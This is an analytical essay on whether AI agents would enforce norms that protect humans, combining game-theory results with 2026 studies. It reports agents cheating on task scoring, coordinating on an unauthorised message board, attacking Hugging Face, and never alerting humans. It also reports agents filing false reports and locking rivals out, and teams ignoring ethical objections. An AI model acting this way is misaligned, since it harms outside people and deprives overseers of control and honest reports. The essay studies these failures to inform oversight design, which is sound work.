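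Gupta and colleagues first tried the set-up on ten programs that followed fixed formulas. When they disabled punishment after 15 rounds, the programs overfished and the stock ran down faster. They then tested seven language models, running each combination of settings ten times. In the harsh environment, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when their starting instructions were altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved there because they fished too little.

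The results are most relevant to enforcement where Gupta and colleagues removed learning from peers, voting, or both.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Learn from peers and vote | about 23 |
| Only vote | 27.1 |
| Only learn from peers | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The first figure isn't in the paper, but it follows from the overall average of 21.0 if every version had the same number of runs. Groups that could only vote lasted longest, and those that started out selfish averaged 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents that see each other's results may imitate short-term winners. In a fishery, those are often the ones that overfish.

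This is a bad sign for norms in populations where agents copy the top earners, but it doesn't test second-order free riding. The language models could punish in every version, so the experiment doesn't show what punishing added. The simple programs copied each other's fishing effort, monitoring and beliefs about fair catches, but not their readiness to punish, so compliers could not displace enforcers. Overfishing also hurt the agents themselves, which gave them a reason to vote for restraint.

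### Competition between groups

Conformity can keep enforcement common in a group, but it doesn't explain how enforcement became common. In a 2003 model by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, when two groups come into conflict, the one with fewer violators is more likely to win, and copies of its members replace the losers. They simulated 128 groups and varied group size from 4 to 256. Cooperation stayed common in small groups even without enforcers, but in much larger groups it lasted only when there were enforcers.

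Enforcers' disadvantage against agents that comply but don't enforce nearly vanishes once violators are rare, so even occasional conflict between groups can outweigh it. When nobody punishes violators, their advantage over compliers doesn't shrink in this way as they become rare.

*Model 11*, a tutorial that rebuilds the 2003 model, explains that members of a defeated group may join the winners instead of dying, and that a more cooperative society can also win by attracting more migrants. Companies that run AI agents could compete in a similar way, and one that was losing customers might switch to its rival's agents.

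Henrich and Boyd describe groups that copy their richer neighbours, so a norm spreads between groups only if each member gains more from it than they lose by keeping it. This kind of competition is likely to work against agents that enforce a norm protecting humans, because keeping the norm makes their group poorer.

In the ten-agent example, with the usual base amount, a company of violators earns 13 per agent and a company of enforcers earns 10. If both start with the same number of agents and grow in proportion to their earnings, the company of violators will have 93% of the agents after ten rounds.

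Humans could change what makes a group win. In the 2003 model, groups win by having fewer violators, not by being richer. In most human societies, groups with fewer violators are probably also richer, but this stops being true when the victims are outsiders. A regulator could make it true again by shrinking or closing companies whose agents harm people. It would have to take more than 3 in payoff per agent per round from a company of violators, averaged over the violations it caught and those it missed.

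Experiments with people fit the original theory. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but didn't punish cooperators more. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* followed lineages of participants in groups of ten. In all four lineages where punishing cost one cent, people punished less at first and then more. But in these experiments, the punishers' own group could gain from cooperation. Rivalry might have had the opposite effect if their group had grown richer by harming someone else.

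### Identical copies

Many AI agents run on the same model. Suppose ten identical agents each count a loss to any copy as their own. None of them then gains by leaving the punishing to another, because a copy bears the loss from punishing either way, so second-order free riding disappears among them. They would also have no reason to punish more than necessary, so if four fines are enough to deter a violator, only four of the agents would fine it.

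This helps with norms that protect the copies. In the ordinary version of the example, a copy that violates the norm by mistake gains 3 and takes a total of 5.4 from the other nine, so the lineage loses 2.4 each round until the copy stops. Four fines take 4 from the punishers and 4 from the violator, so the lineage loses 8. If the fines correct the mistake permanently, the lineage is ahead after four rounds.

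When humans bear the harm, the same violation earns the lineage 3 a round. If the copies stopped it, the lineage would lose 8 in fines and then 3 in every later round. Copies that cared only about each other would let it continue and would have reason to hide it from humans. They might still punish a rival lineage's violators to weaken a competitor. That could protect some people, but not from the largest lineage.

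These conclusions are deduced from payoffs, and real copies may not behave this way. Two copies of a model can work for different owners under conflicting instructions. An agent that has learned to serve its user may treat another copy like any unrelated agent.

### Developers as breeders

If selection removes a trait such as enforcement, developers can restore it by retraining a model or rewriting its instructions, then replacing every copy they control. Boudry and Friederich, answering Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But they call these conditions minimal and argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent designers direct more of it. Designers can introduce changes on purpose, make large leaps instead of small steps, and borrow improvements from other lineages. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication,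 in which breeders select animals for traits such as docility.

Restoring enforcement works only if developers do it often enough. In the group of eight enforcers, one complier and one violator, the number of enforcers per complier falls by a tenth each round. If one agent in ten is always a violator, after 22 rounds the group has fewer than the four enforcers needed to deter violations. A developer could prevent this by restoring the original mix every 20 rounds. That is easy if a round lasts a month, but much harder if agents copy each other every minute.

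A developer who domesticated agents by selecting them for their own good conduct would also have no reason to reject a complier, which is docile, obedient and harmless. Boudry and Friederich are answering the claim that AI agents will become selfish and seek dominance. Their argument gives some reason to expect few violators, but much less reason to expect enforcers.

Hendrycks objects that developers compete too. In one scenario in his paper, less responsible companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents have more options and outperform the others, so safe agents from some developers don't protect anybody from the other developers' agents. Boudry and Friederich reply that a ruthless market isn't the same as blind selection, and they compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies.

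The comparison with aviation fits agents that violate norms, but not agents that comply without punishing violators. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, but a company whose agents decline to punish another company's agents loses no business, because the people harmed aren't its customers. If only one developer restores enforcement, its agents are again at a disadvantage. Requiring all developers to restore enforcement would remove that disadvantage, and Hendrycks accepts that enough global and economic coordination could keep selection in check.

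Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without developers' control could be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that superintelligent AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still treats natural selection as a proven way to produce selfishness and aggression, in software as well as in living things. Agents that launched and paid for their own copies would come close to going feral, and developers might no longer be able to retrain them.

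## Sanctions that are exploited or hit the wrong target

Even if developers keep enforcers in the population, sanctions that fall on the wrong agents won't protect humans. In most of the models described so far, agents punish only violators and agents that shirk enforcement. Outside these models, a violator may also be able to punish an enforcer.

### Retaliation

Suppose that in the earlier group of two violators, four enforcers and four compliers, each violator retaliates by giving up 0.5 per enforcer to reduce that enforcer's payoff by 1. Each violator's payoff drops from −1 to −3, and each enforcer's from −2 to −4. The compliers stay at 0 because they punished nobody, so the violators have no reason to retaliate against them.

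Retaliation makes the second-order problem worse. If an enforcer loses r to retaliation for each violator it fines, compliers end up ahead of enforcers by (k + r) × V instead of k × V. Each violator also loses 2 in the round when it retaliates, but if the enforcers then give up, it earns 3 instead of −1 in every later round and quickly recovers that loss.

In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which human players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, by contrast, students never learned who had punished them. AI agents may find it harder to punish anonymously, because the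 logs that help enforcers prove a violation could also reveal which agents fined the violator.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Antisocial punishment is punishment aimed at those who keep a norm or enforce it. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter measured it among 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment and ten without. A punisher paid one token to take three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them.

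Students punished free riders fairly similarly in every city, but differed much more in how they punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some cities they punished these people as harshly as free riders. The table lists seven of the cities, from the least of this antisocial punishment to the most.

| City | Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Average contribution with punishment |
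|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 cities, the opportunity to punish did not significantly change contributions. Punishing cooperators seems to lower contributions more than punishing free riders raises them. Each extra point of this antisocial punishment in a group was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per member, while each extra point aimed at free riders was associated with 0.5 more. When Herrmann and colleagues allowed for differences between cities, the figures were 1.3 fewer and 0.5 more.

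Revenge probably explains some of the punishment of high contributors. In the pooled data from all the cities, students who had received more punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Other possible motives include resentment of people who make others look bad and a wish to end up with more than others, since each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

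Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This is a correlation among students from 16 cities, so it doesn't prove that strengthening the rule of law would reduce antisocial punishment. The measure is also broad, because it counts a free rider who punishes an equally selfish free rider as antisocial.

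People who punish contributors in this game usually lower their own income, because every other member loses 0.4 tokens for each token a discouraged contributor withholds. Violators of a norm that protects humans would not have this reason to avoid punishing enforcers. When an enforcer stops fining, each violator saves 1 a round, and the extra violations that follow harm only humans.

### When anyone can punish anyone

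Early models usually left out antisocial punishment. In the model of optional participation by Hauert and colleagues, for instance, only contributors can punish, and contributors cannot be punished.

In Rand and Nowak's (2011) *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, a player can cooperate, free-ride or stay out, and can punish any combination of those three groups, which makes 3 × 2³ = 24 types. Without limits on who can punish whom, punishment no longer increases cooperation, and selection favours substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions. Rand and Nowak conclude that players use punishment mostly to protect themselves against competitors, and report experiments with people that fit the model.

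Whether selection favours cooperation depends largely on whether players who stay out can punish cooperators. After a collapse, cooperation restarts when a few of the players who stayed out begin a new project, so it may never restart if those still out can punish them for it. Selection favours cooperation again in a version where free riders can punish cooperators but players who stay out can't.

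In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) are somewhat more optimistic. They also allow every strategy, and find that coordinated punishment can still emerge, although antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long the resulting institutions last.

Fines can sustain any rule, as with Boyd and Richerson's moralists, so the stability results still hold but no longer favour the norm. Suppose nine agents in a group of ten harm humans and fine any agent that refuses to. The one that refuses ends at −9, while each of the others gains 3, spends 1 on the fine and ends at 2. An agent that wanted to protect humans would be better off joining in. Shunning can also work against the norm if agents lose their good standing for reporting a violation, and so can punishment pools if violators control the fund.

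Metanorms make antisocial punishment harder to recognise. A moralist may fine a complier for failing to punish a violator, and a violator may fine the same complier out of spite. Both fines fall on an agent that never harmed anybody. To tell them apart, a human inspector would have to know that the complier had failed to punish.

People can't easily stop each other from retaliating, but a developer could build a system that lets agents sanction only proven violators. Someone would still have to determine who violated a norm.

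### False reports among language-model agents

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What agents compete for | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from simulated users for their posts | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbot service | Simulated users who prefer their answer to a rival's | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
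| Fishery | Fish from a shared lake | A United Nations code on responsible fishing |

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and a successful report removed its target permanently. Agents gave up nothing by reporting, and removing a rival could leave more for everyone else. They therefore had a reason to report too much, unlike enforcers in the theory of costly punishment, who have too little reason to act.

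Half the agents in each group were misaligned. In some simulations, Ye and Steinhardt created these agents by training the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They trained the well-behaved agents in the same simulations on good advice and secure code. In other simulations, instructions led the agents to misbehave. These ranged from a general demand to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to use reports against competitors.

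Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed the agent it named. Nobody had told the agents trained on bad data to misuse reporting, but a much larger share of their reports were false in the marketing and chatbot environments. Well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones. Some of the misaligned marketers wrote in their reasoning that they would report an agent because it sold a similar product. A few used private messages to threaten rivals or to recruit others to report them. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

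The evidence is cleaner for marketing than for chatbots. Chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting at first, so the experimenters told all of them to consider both their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. This instruction may have led some agents to connect the two.

In the fishery, the agents trained on bad data reported mostly real violators. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they acted out of self-interest, since an agent that overfishes leaves less for the rest. But deceptive advertisements and harmful answers mainly hurt users, so a marketer or chatbot gains as much from removing an honest rival as a dishonest one. Reporting went wrong in these two environments, which resemble the human-protecting version of the enforcement problem, while the fishery resembles the ordinary version. Three environments are too few to show that this difference is the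 cause, and agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports even in the fishery.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simplest mechanism with four others:

- *Checked* asks a very small language model to examine the target's recent actions, and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire* also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- *RepVote* gives each reporter a reputation. A check takes place only when the reports against a target carry enough combined weight.
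- *EscRepVote* does the same, but lowers a reporter's reputation further with each successive false report.

If a reporter has filed v valid reports and f false ones, its reputation is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + penalty),

where the penalty is f under RepVote and 3 × f(f + 1) ÷ 2 under EscRepVote. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check. An agent with four valid reports and two false ones is still at 2/3 under RepVote, but drops to 0.375 under EscRepVote. To file ten false reports and stay at 2/3, it needs 20 valid ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote.

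The next table shows how well each mechanism separated violators from compliant agents when bad training data had caused the misalignment. Higher scores are better, and removing agents at random would score 1.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
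| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. Backfire did much better than EscRepVote when agents were explicitly instructed to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 against 1.83 in the chatbot environment, because those agents soon got themselves removed. But Backfire also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and it did worse than chance in the chatbot environment with the agents trained on bad data. Ye and Steinhardt conclude from these results that systems should judge reporters by their record instead of by single reports, and should increase penalties with repeated abuse.

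EscRepVote used the checking model less than Checked did in eight of the 12 combinations. Across all 12, its use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's. These scores measure which agents the mechanisms removed, not whether the remaining agents broke fewer rules, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the simulated users avoided.

The escalating penalty could also cause problems over longer periods, because the reputation of an honest agent that is right nine times out of ten drops to about 0.36 after 100 reports and keeps falling. A permanent system would probably have to forgive old mistakes. EscRepVote also doesn't address second-order free riding, since an agent that never reports anyone keeps its starting reputation of 2/3 without risk. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could require agents to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds.

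### Sanctions that don't discipline anyone

An agent can also misdirect sanctions without any apparent plan. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Herrmann and colleagues' game with six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that the models pick a level that suits the type of game and don't adjust it in response to what happens.

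| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Last-round contribution with punishment | Whom the models punished more, over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | High contributors |
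| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | Low contributors |

The opportunity to punish slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every size, whereas it raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents don't seem to have punished out of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, and two of the three models that mostly punished high contributors already did so in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge. But the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines, so the agents may have lacked the information to retaliate.

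Teo also tried four names for the same sanction: "deduction" (used in the main results), "punishment", "fee" and "points". Harsher words didn't consistently lower contributions, and Teo takes this as evidence that the sanction's cost was responsible, not its name. Still, the 14-billion model contributed 10.70 tokens in the last round under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", a bigger difference than punishment itself made. With "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.03, more than without any punishment.

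The agents answered in text, and the program recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number in the answer, so the models may have punished more than the results suggest. Teo expects this to have little effect on the finding about whom they punished, but treats that finding as secondary because it changed with model size and wording. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The study is a reason to test whom an agent punishes before relying on it as an enforcer, but it is weak evidence about how current agents would behave.

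### Correcting mistakes when the victims are human

Enforcers will sometimes punish innocent agents and sometimes miss violators. When a norm protects agents from each other, the victims of both mistakes are agents, who can complain to other agents. When the norm protects humans, a wrongly punished agent can still complain, but a person defrauded by an agent may not know about the fraud or may have no way to reach the enforcers.

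Suppose an institution wrongly punishes ten agents a month and misses ten violations that each harm a human. If 90% of the wrongly punished agents complain but only 20% of the harmed humans do, it receives 11 complaints. The institution then requires stronger evidence, and wrongful punishments fall to four while missed violations rise to 20. Complaints drop to about eight, even though mistakes have risen from 20 to 24, so anyone judging by complaints would think the institution had improved. If the harmed humans had instead been agents who complained at the 90% rate, complaints would have risen from 18 to about 22. Over time, an institution that responds to complaints could become steadily more lenient towards agents that harm humans.

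One reply is that legal systems face the same problem and have ways to deal with it, such as appeals, rules of evidence and independent review. Herrmann and colleagues' results give this some support, since people's informal sanctions seemed to work better in countries with a stronger rule of law. Ye and Steinhardt suggest an automatic check that takes few resources, followed by one that takes more. They also suggest milder penalties, such as temporary suspension, which do less damage when they hit an innocent agent.

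But these repairs weaken deterrence. If the rules of evidence let enforcers prove only half of all violations, the group of ten needs seven enforcers instead of four to make violating unprofitable. Appeals also take time, and a violator that stays active during its appeal can gain another 3 each round. If accused agents have to stop during their appeals, a competitor can use a false report to shut down an honest agent until its appeal is decided.

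Human review is more practical for correcting wrongful punishments than for finding missed violations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are violators, and an automatic check flags 18 of them along with 49 innocent agents. A person who spent half an hour on each flagged case could clear the innocent agents in about 34 hours. The other two violators are among the 933 unflagged agents. Reviewers picking from these at random would have to examine about 273, which would take about 137 hours, to have an even chance of finding at least one violator.

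Reviewers would know better where to look if people could easily report harm. But agents could pose as injured customers to get a rival removed. Reviewers could judge reporting agents by their record, as EscRepVote does, but most people who complain would be doing so for the first time and would have no record.

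## What AI agents did when others broke the rules

Ye and Steinhardt gave their agents a way to report each other. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents saw other agents break a rule that protected outsiders, in a situation nobody had set up to study how they would respond. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

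Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking task. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages, and about 1,200 came to share an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many about ways to cheat on the task. About 700 agents took part in the attack, mostly because they hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their answers.

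### Joining, declining and keeping quiet

The attack harmed a company and its users rather than the agents, so a norm against it would have protected humans. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Another kept using stolen access but wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

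Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined altogether to take part. It decided that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. They don't describe it warning anyone or trying to stop the others, so it behaved like a complier. There may have been more such agents, because the search for signs that agents knew they were breaking the rules covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

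In one case an agent did stop another from bothering a human. An agent that had gained access to an email account wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact, and the first agent obeyed. But the veto took only a short message, and the first agent had asked for it. Wijk and colleagues think the vetoing agent probably took part in the attack, and its name on the board differs from a leading attacker's by only one capital letter. The vetoing agent may have resembled the "informants" in D'Orsogna and colleagues' game, who harmed others while punishing people who did the same.

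Probably no agent told a human about the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model scan about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans or tried to. It found between three and six real cases of agents considering it, and no cases of agents trying. One agent thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another noted that there was no user to notify. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. The attack faded because most of the agents involved stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably due to some outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

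All these findings rely heavily on AI analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they read about. The investigators checked samples by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Their transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

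Even so, an unreliable scan can be informative when it finds nothing. If there were five reports to a human, and the scan had a 50% chance of catching each one, it would miss all five about 3% of the time, assuming the misses were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the model consistently failed to recognise reports, or hid them.

### Rules the agents kept among themselves

The same agents developed rules for their joint work and often followed them. An agent could "own" a piece of shared work, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, only one agent had permission to write to a shared location. When that agent's file disappeared and the agent didn't respond, a teammate with a backup copy hesitated to break the rule. The teammate looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup only after nobody objected. The first agent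 later returned and thanked the teammate.

The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another saw many agents ignoring a hold and, like a complier, kept respecting it but did nothing about them. A third found that somebody had changed its shared work despite its hold, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. Wijk and colleagues describe no penalties for agents that ignored a hold, so the rules seem to have depended mainly on agents being willing to follow them.

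Near the end, some agents also began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, after one had accidentally posted under another's name. Nineteen agents had published keys and signed 429 messages by July 13. Signatures could help with remedies such as shunning, which depend on agents knowing who did what. But the agents used them to authorise joint work, and at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

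Some agents also risked ending their own run or failing their task by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. One agent had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent's own attempt had little value left and that the result could save hundreds of others, and the first agent decided to go ahead. This pressure was a mild form of enforcement, but it upheld a norm of helping other agents cheat.

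Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that encouraged others to do generally useful work while concentrating on their own task. This is only limited evidence against free riding, because many volunteers had little to lose. They were near the end of their runs or believed they had already disqualified themselves. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment dropped its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to others.

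Most agents also expected to gain something from the joint work. An analysis agent classified the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring or gain access to it | 97 |
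| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain access that would be useful more generally | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help their peers or the group | 21 |

A general way to cheat would have helped nearly every agent on the board, including those that worked on it, whereas stopping the attack would have helped only outsiders. The agents cooperated where they shared a benefit and didn't enforce the norm where they had none, as the theory predicts for self-interested agents. One would expect the same from identical copies that care about each other, and about 95% of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But their training or situation could also have produced this behaviour.

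### Why nobody raised the alarm

The agents probably stayed silent partly because they had no obvious way to report. That can't easily be the whole explanation, because they had found ways to reach the internet, and at least one could send email. Although they spent days looking for ways around the scoring, the agents that noticed they had nobody to tell didn't try to find someone. A developer could test this explanation by giving agents a simple way to contact a human and checking whether they use it.

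Training may have made the agents too deferential to each other. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role. An agent that treats messages from its peers as instructions would be a poor enforcer. The problem may not be limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, so that incident doesn't show whether other kinds of training would avoid the problem.

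The tasks also encouraged violations. Between 30% and 40% of them may have been impossible to solve by the permitted method, so an agent with such a task could succeed only by cheating. For the agents in the best position to report the attack, alerting OpenAI would probably have meant ending their own runs, exposing their own cheating and losing the help of the board.

Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, so peer influence may also have played a part, as it did in Check Point's scripted test. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have been looking for a justification, which makes it hard to tell how much the other agents influenced them.

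This also makes the agents on the board a poor sample of AI agents in general. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those on the board made up 6% of them. The others may have been more law-abiding, but they had little chance to respond to an attack they didn't know about. Any developer relying on enforcers would have a problem if agents that follow the rules rarely go where others break them, because they would rarely see the violations they are meant to punish.

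Selection had little chance to change the agents' behavior, because the events took place over a few days and the agents weren't competing to leave copies. The incident is therefore evidence about whether agents start out willing to enforce a norm, not how long they would stay willing. But Anderson expects accounts of the incident to appear in future training data, where they might slightly strengthen later agents' tendency to form such groups.

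### Agents that punish rivals

Agents do impose harsh sanctions on each other when their own work is at stake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first they didn't know about each other. They soon concluded that someone was sabotaging them, and began shutting down each other's work and locking each other out of the system.

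The outcome depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked out the rest. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

So some agents are willing to involve a human, at least when that could settle their own dispute. The experiment also weakens the idea that identical copies will treat each other's losses as their own, because these copies fought over conflicting instructions. But the agents that locked out rivals were protecting their own work, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents would act to protect strangers, as an agent trying to stop the attack on Hugging Face would have done.

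### Warnings on Moltbook

Criticism is a much milder sanction, and agents have had many opportunities to use it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined whether agents would challenge posts that gave others potentially risky instructions. The study covered 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents, all run by software called OpenClaw.

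The study scored each post for instructions by counting words and phrases such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", then dividing by the length of the post. Any post with a score above zero counted as "action-inducing", so a single "should" was enough. By this measure, 7,173 posts, or 18.4%, contained instructions. The study also used keywords to sort the comments. Those with words or phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "against rules" counted as norm enforcement, while others counted as endorsement, toxic language or neither.

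Posts with instructions received a larger share of norm-enforcing replies than other posts did, and a slightly smaller share of endorsements. Toxic replies were rare in both cases. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but they show it in a chart without giving percentages or describing a statistical test.

The keyword matches could have other explanations. A post that tells agents never to run untrusted code contains instruction words, and a comment agreeing that such code is unsafe would count as enforcement against the post. The method doesn't identify which instructions were dangerous. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether anybody followed the instructions or whether a warning stopped them.

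Comments were scarce too. The archive contains 5,712, so at least 85% of its posts have none. Most risky instructions therefore probably went unchallenged, although the archive consists of periodic snapshots and may be missing some replies.

An agent gives up almost nothing by posting a critical comment, so it can post one and still be a complier. Such comments are weak evidence that agents would give up money, computing time or a useful partner to punish a violator. The agents that might follow a bad instruction, and their owners, are also the ones most at risk from it, so warning them is closer to protecting other members of the group than to protecting outsiders.

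It is unclear how many of the warnings came from AI agents. Manik and Wang treat everything in the archive as the work of autonomous agents, but people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a person could post there while posing as an agent. People may therefore have written or ordered some of the apparent enforcement, though Wiz's findings don't establish how much.

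### Objections inside a team

Moltbook provides no evidence on what happens after an agent objects, but research on teams of AI agents provides a little. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied whether agents trained to behave well individually would also behave well in an AI organization, which they define as a group of agents that work towards a common goal. The research dates from April, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) brought it back into the news in November. The study used 12 simulated tasks in consulting and software development, so it isn't field evidence.

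On average, AI agents did not intervene when others broke the rules. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that teams of agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused tasks more often, and the work they did produce was less harmful. In one task, a lender could earn more by charging higher rates to borrowers with poor credit. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. The ethics gap was smaller for the newer Opus 4.5 in the consulting tasks where agents communicated by email.

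The borrowers were outside the team, so its members lost nothing when they treated borrowers badly. Some agents raised ethical objections, but EconoTimes reports that colleagues sometimes ignored them and went ahead. On the OpenAI agents' message board, the veto had worked because the agent that wanted to send the email had asked for permission and was willing to accept a refusal. An objection without a penalty does little to stop an agent that is unwilling to accept a refusal.

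Division of labour made matters worse, because agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting profits, sometimes lost sight of the ethical goal of the whole task. One of the OpenAI agents had likewise dismissed the idea of reporting exposed credentials because that wasn't its task. If agents tend to neglect anything outside their assignment, developers may get more enforcement by assigning it to particular agents than by expecting it from all of them.
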